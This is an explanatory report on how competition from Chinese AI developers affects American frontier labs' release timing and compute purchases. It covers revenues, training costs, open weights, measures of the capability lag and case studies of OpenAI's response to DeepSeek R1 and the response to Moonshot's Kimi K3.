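# How competition from foreign AI models affects frontier developers' release pace and demand for computing

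## Who competes, and how models are trained, released and run

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. As of December 2026, the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Their strongest foreign rivals are Chinese companies, most of which charge far less and publish models for anyone to download. Training and running such models takes compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A good model from abroad could change how soon an American company releases its next model and how much compute it contracts to buy. Both effects are hard to measure because the American companies also compete with one another and serve customers whose demand is growing very fast.

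### The developers and their income

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses for building its models into their own software. It has also started selling advertising, at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Delo.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, cites reporting that about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, and that answering the rest costs OpenAI $3.9 billion a year.

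Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. It sells no advertising, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The $16.3 billion in revenue is for the first half of 2026 and is about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Google's DeepMind division builds the Gemini models. The parent company earns most of its money from advertising and also rents out computing, so it can fund models for years without making a profit on them.

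Similarly, Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, makes the Qwen models and earns from them largely through its cloud business. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes this as typical of China, where vendors depend more on cloud platforms and project contracts than on subscriptions. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also sells models this way.

The smaller Chinese developers are not backed by large retail or advertising businesses. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. That month, Malay Mail's *As China’s ‘AI Tigers’ go public, analysts warn of mounting costs* (2026) described Z.ai as a supplier to Chinese businesses and MiniMax as a consumer company. Z.ai has since shifted to selling access online, which cut the share of its revenue from installing models on customers' own systems from 73.7% in 2025 to 13.5%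 in the first half of 2026, 张 reports. MiniMax earns money from selling access to businesses and from video and companion apps, in which about 6% of users paid in the first nine months of 2025. Moonshot, the Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, also sells access and has begun to ask for licence fees.

DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer first financed, has the most uncertain revenue of the six Chinese companies. The research firm Rhodium Group put its revenue at a yearly rate of $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI put it at about $1 billion. Yet Fortune (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly $120 million a year. These figures are consistent only if sales rose very steeply over the summer, so the higher estimate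 deserves some caution. This uncertainty hardly affects the overall comparison. Even with DeepSeek at $1 billion, the six companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, though the figures for Alibaba and ByteDance mostly leave out AI income from outside their model-access services.

Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known European developer. It sells businesses and governments access to its models and help running them on their own machines.

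### From experiment to inference

Researchers begin developing a model with a long series of experiments, in which they train small versions, vary the design or the data, and keep what works. They also generate artificial training data and train some models that they never release. The final training run, which produces the released model, comes after this work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both of which disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares.

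To price the runs themselves, Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations each one took:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip for an hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and they assumed 15–35% for most of training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists 1.5 × 10^25 operations for training Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model of 2025. On Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, that run would take about 17 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $34 million.

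If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that follows the leaders can save much of it by reading their papers or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. (Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.) A follower should then spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded, although Denain and Wu call that a lower bound. The evidence is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

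The final run has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it useful by first training it on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which means having the model attempt many tasks and adjusting it according to how well each attempt scores. Luong describes how Z.ai has trained separate expert models for reasoning, coding and multi-step tasks at this stage and then merged their skills into one model. During reinforcement learning, the model generates a great deal of text, and chips run further below their peak speed while it does so.

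Safety testing begins after training or near the end of it. Developers check, for example, whether the model can help with cyberattacks and whether it refuses when it should. The tests need far fewer chips than training, but they can take weeks, which matters to a company that wants to release before a rival.

Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, begins after release and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Its cost grows with every customer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only about a twentieth of OpenAI's total, and most of the rest went to experiments and inference. The split varies between companies. 张 reports an estimate that DeepSeek devotes more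 than 70% of its compute to training.

### Open weights, tokens and rented chips

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, given enough hardware. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed reseller. People often call open-weight models "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that for AI the phrase mainly means open weights. Their training data and code often stay private.

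Publishing a model's weights spreads it quickly, but the developer loses control over the price because any company with suitable chips can sell the same model for less. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, according to 张. Moonshot has tried to collect some of what other companies earn from its models. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate commercial agreement from any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue, and Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earn from K3.

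Not every Chinese model is open. In August 2026, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top "Max" series. Three months later, it released a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, to subscribers only and announced no plan to publish the weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, and quote prices per million tokens. The text a customer sends usually costs less per token than the text the model writes back, so comparisons often use a blended price that assumes three tokens in for every one out. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens in January 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20, according to Luong. Price per token is an imperfect guide to the cost of a task, because one model may write many more tokens than another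 to finish it.

Models are trained and run in data centres, and most developers own very few. Data centres are measured by the electrical power they draw, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. At that price, the roughly 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that the largest developers now plan infrastructure far beyond their profits, and possibly beyond what they could raise from investors on their own. They therefore rent data centres on contracts lasting years, while cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle pay for the buildings and chips. Anthropic's commitments alone exceed $500 billion. Google DeepMind is the exception among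 the three American leaders, since its parent owns the hardware.

Chinese developers also rent computing power, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* describes them as major customers of China's large cloud companies. They are constrained by money and by US export controls, which limit the chips that can reach China. When MiniMax released its M4 model, its founder gave it 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*.

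### Releases since January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 made foreign competition a concern for American developers and their investors. In the summer of 2026, five notable Chinese models came out in eight weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*, and R1 no longer looked like a single surprise. American developers have since pulled ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models and Kimi K3.1 Pro first among Chinese ones, and puts the lag, the time a rival needs to match a leading model, at three to nine months. The table draws on these reports and on Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Dataconomy and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

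| Date | Release | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Near the frontier despite US chip controls (Luong) |
| February 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 | M2.5 came first and GLM-5 third in a weekly count of tokens used (Dataconomy) |
| June 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Highest-ranked open model at the time (Los Angeles Times) |
| July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | Third on a broad index of capability; weights out on 27 July (Xinhua) |
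| August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | First "Max" model with a promise of open weights (OhmyNews) |
| By mid-November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Epoch AI) |
| November 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Largest open-weight model by parameters (People's Daily) |
| By early December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | A stronger version to follow (Global Times) |

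### From a rival's model to a compute contract

The argument that foreign rivals drive American demand for compute has several steps. A foreign developer releases a model close to the best American one. The American company brings its next release forward to keep customers, and perhaps cuts its prices. Lower prices increase use, which requires more chips for inference. Staying ahead also requires a bigger training run, with more experiments before it. To get the chips, the company signs a multiyear compute contract that leaves it dependent on the cloud provider.

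Each step is plausible, but each has other possible causes. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on the day President Xi Jinping opened a national AI conference in Shanghai, and Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* judged that this was probably no coincidence. The conference could explain that date without any pressure from a rival's model. Growth in computing is also hard to attribute to competition. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity roughly tripled from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, before R1 came out, and roughly tripled again to 1.9 by the end of 2025. These figures show no sign of a jump after R1, though growth might have slowed without it. Anthropic's fourteenfold rise in revenue would have forced it to find more chips even if China had produced no models.

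Price competition could also reduce developers' demand for computing. Kai-Fu Lee, whose startup 01.ai sells open models, told the Los Angeles Times that without the Chinese models OpenAI and Anthropic "would be laughing all the way to the bank". If he is right, cheap rivals take away some of the income that pays for compute, which may lead the two companies to sign smaller computing contracts.

The difference in timescales makes it even harder to link a cloud contract to any one rival. Anthropic's large cloud agreements run for seven to ten years, while Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro in about four months.

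## How far foreign models trail the leading American ones

The sooner a foreign model matches an American developer's best work, the more pressure it puts on that developer. Most careful estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models about six or seven months behind the best American ones. Estimates for a single model vary much more, from a few weeks to eight months, depending on the tests and on what counts as matching. Research on the lag concentrates on China because developers elsewhere are further behind. For example, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on a capability index run by Epoch AI, while OpenAI's o3, then three weeks old, scored 146.8.

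### How to measure a lag

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful for comparison once most models can solve nearly all of it. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has reached that point. Moonshot AI lists scores of 93.5% for its Kimi K3, 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 91.2% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although the three models differ widely on harder tests.

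The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

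expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

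The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

With scores on one scale, the lag at any score S is a subtraction:

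lag at S = date a rival first reaches S − date a leader first reached S

The lag between American and foreign models depends on the score at which it is measured. In scores from Epoch AI, GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed that mark with 151.6 on 20 April 2026, a lag of 256 days, or 8.4 months. Measured at 151.6, the lag is only 5.0 months, because the first American model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Both figures are correct. They differ because capability rises in jumps when companies release models, and K2.6 passed several months' worth of American scores in one day.

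The 5.0-month figure, like nearly all published figures, is backward-looking. It measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. A forward-looking figure would measure how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. That lag matters more to a company estimating how long its newest model will stay unmatched, but nobody can measure it until the rival catches up.

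### Epoch AI's results

Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones and, separately, open-weight models from any country with closed ones. People often confuse the two comparisons.

| Comparison | Period | When the follower counts as level | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese v American | 2023 to late 2025 | Within 1 point | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight v closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
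| Open-weight v closed | January to May 2026 | Not significantly worse | 4 months |
| Open-weight v closed, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | Strictly higher score | 6 months |

For the first comparison, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. This lag grows by a day for every day without a new Chinese record and drops when one arrives, which is when news coverage tends to appear. The lag reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

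Open-weight models can't be much closer to the frontier than Chinese models in 2026, because the leading open-weight models are nearly all Chinese. The table shows a much smaller gap for open-weight models partly because it includes earlier years, when American companies also published strong open models. In 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, briefly closing the gap. The rest of the difference comes largely from the rule for calling two models level. Epoch AI's 2026 study used a lenient rule. It refitted the index many times on resampled scores and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring a higher score instead adds two months to the gap, which brings it close to the Chinese–American average.

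Later estimates are also close to that average. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December, gives six and a half months. Chinese developers have therefore not caught up, but distillation has helped them stay within about seven months of the leading American models despite having far less computing power.

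Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. A percentage gap shrinks whenever both sides approach the top score on an ageing test, even if the follower is no closer in time. It can also widen quickly when the tests change. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a weighted set of benchmarks, recently revised its index, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for made-up facts. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the revised index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Both the newer American models and the revision contribute to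 that gap.

### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, and a developer can train on them, or on very similar ones, without meaning to cheat. Organisers of private benchmarks keep the questions secret. If Chinese developers tune their models more closely to public tests than American developers do, an index built mainly on those tests will understate their lag. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its 2026 estimate.

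A comparison of 17 benchmarks, made before Kimi K3 came out, estimated how far open models trailed closed ones. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, the most recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changed the results after mid-2024. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

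The private figure may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's open weights through another hosting company that promises not to store anything, instead of using the developer's own service. These companies sometimes serve a model with small faults that lower its scores. Testers can compare several hosts, but subtle faults are hard to rule out. Some of the private benchmarks may also favour closed models, because OpenAI had access to part of one and the questions of others have passed through American developers' services. All three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison were private, so some of the difference may reflect the type of task.

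Hosting faults are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a largely private set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. A slightly faulty host would not lower a model's score by 50 points, and OpenAI's access to some of the problems would not raise Anthropic's scores.

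### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, the previous large open-weight release. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Most of the parameters are divided into 896 "experts", and the model sends each token to 16 of them, plus two that handle every token. This keeps K3 affordable to run despite its size.

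In early results from Arena, a site where people vote on the output of competing models, K3 ranked first for building web pages, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate that it trailed by six to eight months.

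The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed the evidence benchmark by benchmark in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of them test vision or multi-step computer tasks, and none covers long documents, cybersecurity or research mathematics.

The choice of index matters even more. Using the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in July, scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Using a preliminary, unofficial ECI score of 155.5, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 when comparing the two countries' trend lines instead of individual models. Short coding jobs and multi-step tasks, where K3 is strongest, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. This makes the index a questionable measure of general capability, but American developers still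 have reason to take K3 seriously because businesses pay for those tasks.

Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Extending that line from earlier releases would have predicted the score, so the release is only weak evidence that Chinese progress has sped up. Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a lag of about eight months based only on the quality of K3's pre-training.

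American company leaders and officials gave a similar range. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had seen estimates as low as four months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*. A month before K3, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had put the American lead at six to nine months, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow AI development, but he gives no number of months in the passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. All three men have a stake in the answer, because a short lead supports the case against regulation and for tighter chip controls, and a long one reassures investors.

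### Government tests

Governments have less reason than developers to favor either side, and they can test abilities that developers leave out of their announcements. In spring 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

A week after K3's release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed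 to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test simulates a break-in to a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results again placed K3 between its Chinese predecessor and the American leaders:

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete break-ins |
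| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The two institutes did not convert these scores into months, and they call the results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. Still, the shortfall is much larger than K3's place near the top of general rankings would suggest. It may be specific to cybersecurity. One hypothesis Mowshowitz discusses is that K3 learned partly from the answers of Fable 5, which refuses most requests of this kind. He summarises UK AISI's estimates for models before K3 as a lag of four to seven months on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten a year earlier.

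### Models that developers hold back

Every lag described so far is measured from the date an American company released a model, but the company may have had the model for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June.

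When a Chinese model reaches that level, its measured lag will be three and a half months longer if the researcher counts from February instead of June. RANE's *China Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) noted that the rankings placing K3 third omitted Mythos.

Mythos substantially changes the forward-looking lag but not K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 scored well below Mythos and matched older models that were already public. scaling01 derived an ECI score of about 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's published figures, and projected that the Chinese trend line would reach that score around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That would be 11 months after the April announcement, about twice K3's backward-looking lag.

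Chinese developers probably hold models back for less time than American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that they tend to rush models out, and adds two months, a personal estimate by its author, to Epoch AI's seven-month average to account for this. The true difference in holding time varies, and it may have been unusually large in the summer of 2026, because the US government had temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable and had told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reported. K3 therefore came out when these restrictions had been slowing the American releases it was compared with.

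Public release dates are the right ones to use for competition over customers, since nobody can buy an unreleased model. A lead in unreleased models also matters, because a company that has already trained a stronger model can respond to a rival by releasing it, without waiting for a new training run.

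## How a rival's release changes release dates

A developer with a finished model can release it immediately or hold it back for more testing and polish. Waiting shrinks its lead, so it should release sooner when a rival is closer behind. Events since January 2025 only partly support this. American developers have changed launch dates, prices and access within days or weeks of a rival's release. But no Chinese model has visibly led an American developer to release a flagship model months earlier, and the best-documented reactions were to other American companies.

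### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose a developer expects a rival to match its finished model on a fixed date, L months from now. If it releases today, it will have the best model on the market for L months. If it waits d months, it will have L − d. So

share of the lead lost = d ÷ L

Delaying a release by a month for testing uses up a larger share of a developer's lead as the rival gets closer. If the lead is seven months, roughly the average over Chinese models, a one-month delay uses up 14% of it and a three-month delay uses up 43%. If the lead is four months, the low estimate that Greg Brockman mentioned after Kimi K3, the same delays use up 25% and 75%.

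The result changes if the rival can match the model only by copying it after release, for example by distillation. If copying takes seven months, the developer has a seven-month lead no matter when it releases, so a delay only postpones that lead. At a discount rate of 20% a year, receiving the same income a month later reduces its value by about 1.5%, a small loss for a month of testing.

Most rivals probably do some of both. If each month of delay sets the rival back by a fraction f of a month, the share of the lead lost is (1 − f) × d ÷ L.

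| How far the rival depends on copying | Lost from a 7-month lead by a 1-month delay | Lost from a 4-month lead by a 1-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (f = 0) | 14% | 25% |
| Half (f = 0.5) | 7% | 12.5% |
| Entirely (f = 1) | None | None |

Nobody has measured f. Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5, was clearly part of how Moonshot built K3 but nowhere near all of it. The release dates support this view, because K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 went on general sale, which left little time for copying to account for most of K3. For Chinese rivals f is therefore probably well below one, so American developers do lose some of their lead by waiting.

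More post-training before release can lengthen a company's lead. If an extra month of it improves the model as much as the rival improves in that month, the delay doesn't shrink the lead. The company can also use the model in its own research before releasing it, so it gives up sales during the delay but still benefits from its best model.

L should be the lead over the nearest rival, which for an American developer is usually another American developer. If Anthropic will match an OpenAI model in three weeks, OpenAI would lose its whole time in first place by delaying a month, whether the Chinese companies are four months behind or seven. The Chinese lag matters most when something holds back several American companies at once, as US government restrictions held back Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

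### What a lead is worth

Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. The company also said that each new version of Claude had increased sales. Customers can also leave quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many of Anthropic's large clients had no long-term contract, and that nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers.

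The 80% figure exaggerates what a lead is worth, though. Anthropic replaces its models every few months and its customers tend to move to the newest one, so most of its revenue would come from recent models even if it had no rivals. Estimating the lead's value would require knowing how much revenue Anthropic loses when its newest model is no longer the best.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 145% in the second. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to rivals'. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable came with unpopular rules on keeping customers' data, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Astra came out on 3 September, though, so it can have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the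 summer. Even if weaker models caused the whole slowdown, Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in three months.

Part of the reason is that customers can't switch everything at once. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which large companies have built into the systems they use to test and ship software. A company with customers like these can wait longer than the formula suggests, because the formula counts months in first place, not dollars.

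The effect of a leading model's absence is less clear. In June 2026 the US government abruptly forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos (Chen 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argues that the government's unpredictable handling of access to such models drove customers towards Chinese ones. It cites token figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Customers there used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. These figures fit the argument, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month, and a strong new model would have attracted customers anyway.

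### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free-to-use reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store and American technology shares were falling. On the evening of 27 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price, promised "much better models" and said "we will pull up some releases". The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman vows ‘better models’* reported this as a promise to fast-track products. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January.

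OpenAI had planned o3-mini before R1 came out, although it can look like a response to R1. The company announced o3 and the smaller o3-mini on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. Altman said then that he expected to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. On 17 January, three days before R1, he wrote that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks.

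| Release | OpenAI's plan before R1 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Free access to o3-mini | Not announced | Altman promised it on 23 January |
| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | 16 April 2025 |
| An open-weight model | Not announced | 5 August 2025 |

R1 can have moved o3-mini's release by a few days at most. The full o3 came later than Altman had suggested. In February he said that OpenAI would fold it into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately, and in April he changed his mind. Perhaps OpenAI would have taken even longer without R1, or perhaps R1 led it to bring forward other products whose planned dates it had never published. Altman's post was also more cautious than its best-known line. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reported that he went on to say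 OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research plan.

OpenAI changed the terms on which it offered its models more than it changed their release dates. Three days after R1's release, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. Users could see R1's full reasoning but not that of OpenAI's models, and in early February OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning.

OpenAI also turned towards open weights. On the day o3-mini came out, Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history on openness and that he wanted a different open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Asked about DeepSeek in the same session, he said OpenAI would make better models but have a smaller lead than in previous years.

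On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, together called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek's R1 changed what OpenAI released, because it ended a long-standing policy that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly questioned within two weeks of R1. However, DeepSeek was not the only source of pressure, since Meta had been publishing strong open models for two years. OpenAI also did not rush the release, which came 197 days after R1. Altman postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests.

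### After Kimi K3

When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, nobody at OpenAI repeated Altman's promise. In an interview five days later, carried by The Straits Times, Brockman called K3 "a pretty good model" and said that OpenAI's early spending on computing and research still gave it "a huge advantage". He expected companies to compete on how well and how cheaply their models complete tasks. He also promised more "very, very special models" from the leading developers but didn't say when.

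Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe it as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price, which looks like a response to a cheaper Chinese competitor. Anthropic cannot have trained and tested the model in eight days, so any response was at most a slight shift in the launch date or a change in price, and the price is much easier to change at short notice.

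OpenAI and Anthropic also launch models often. Based on their published dates, a new model from one of them was eight days away or less on at least 47 of the 139 days from 9 June to 25 October 2026. A date picked at random had about a one-in-three chance of being as close to a launch as K3's was, so the timing of Opus 5 is weak evidence that Anthropic was reacting to Moonshot.

The leading companies did not rush to release new models. On 27 August, Sina's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) observed that they had begun to hold back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had advanced the frontier in the almost two months since GPT-5.6, as concern about safety grew. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week after the article, 49 days after K3. If K3 sped up that release, the effect was too small to see from outside.

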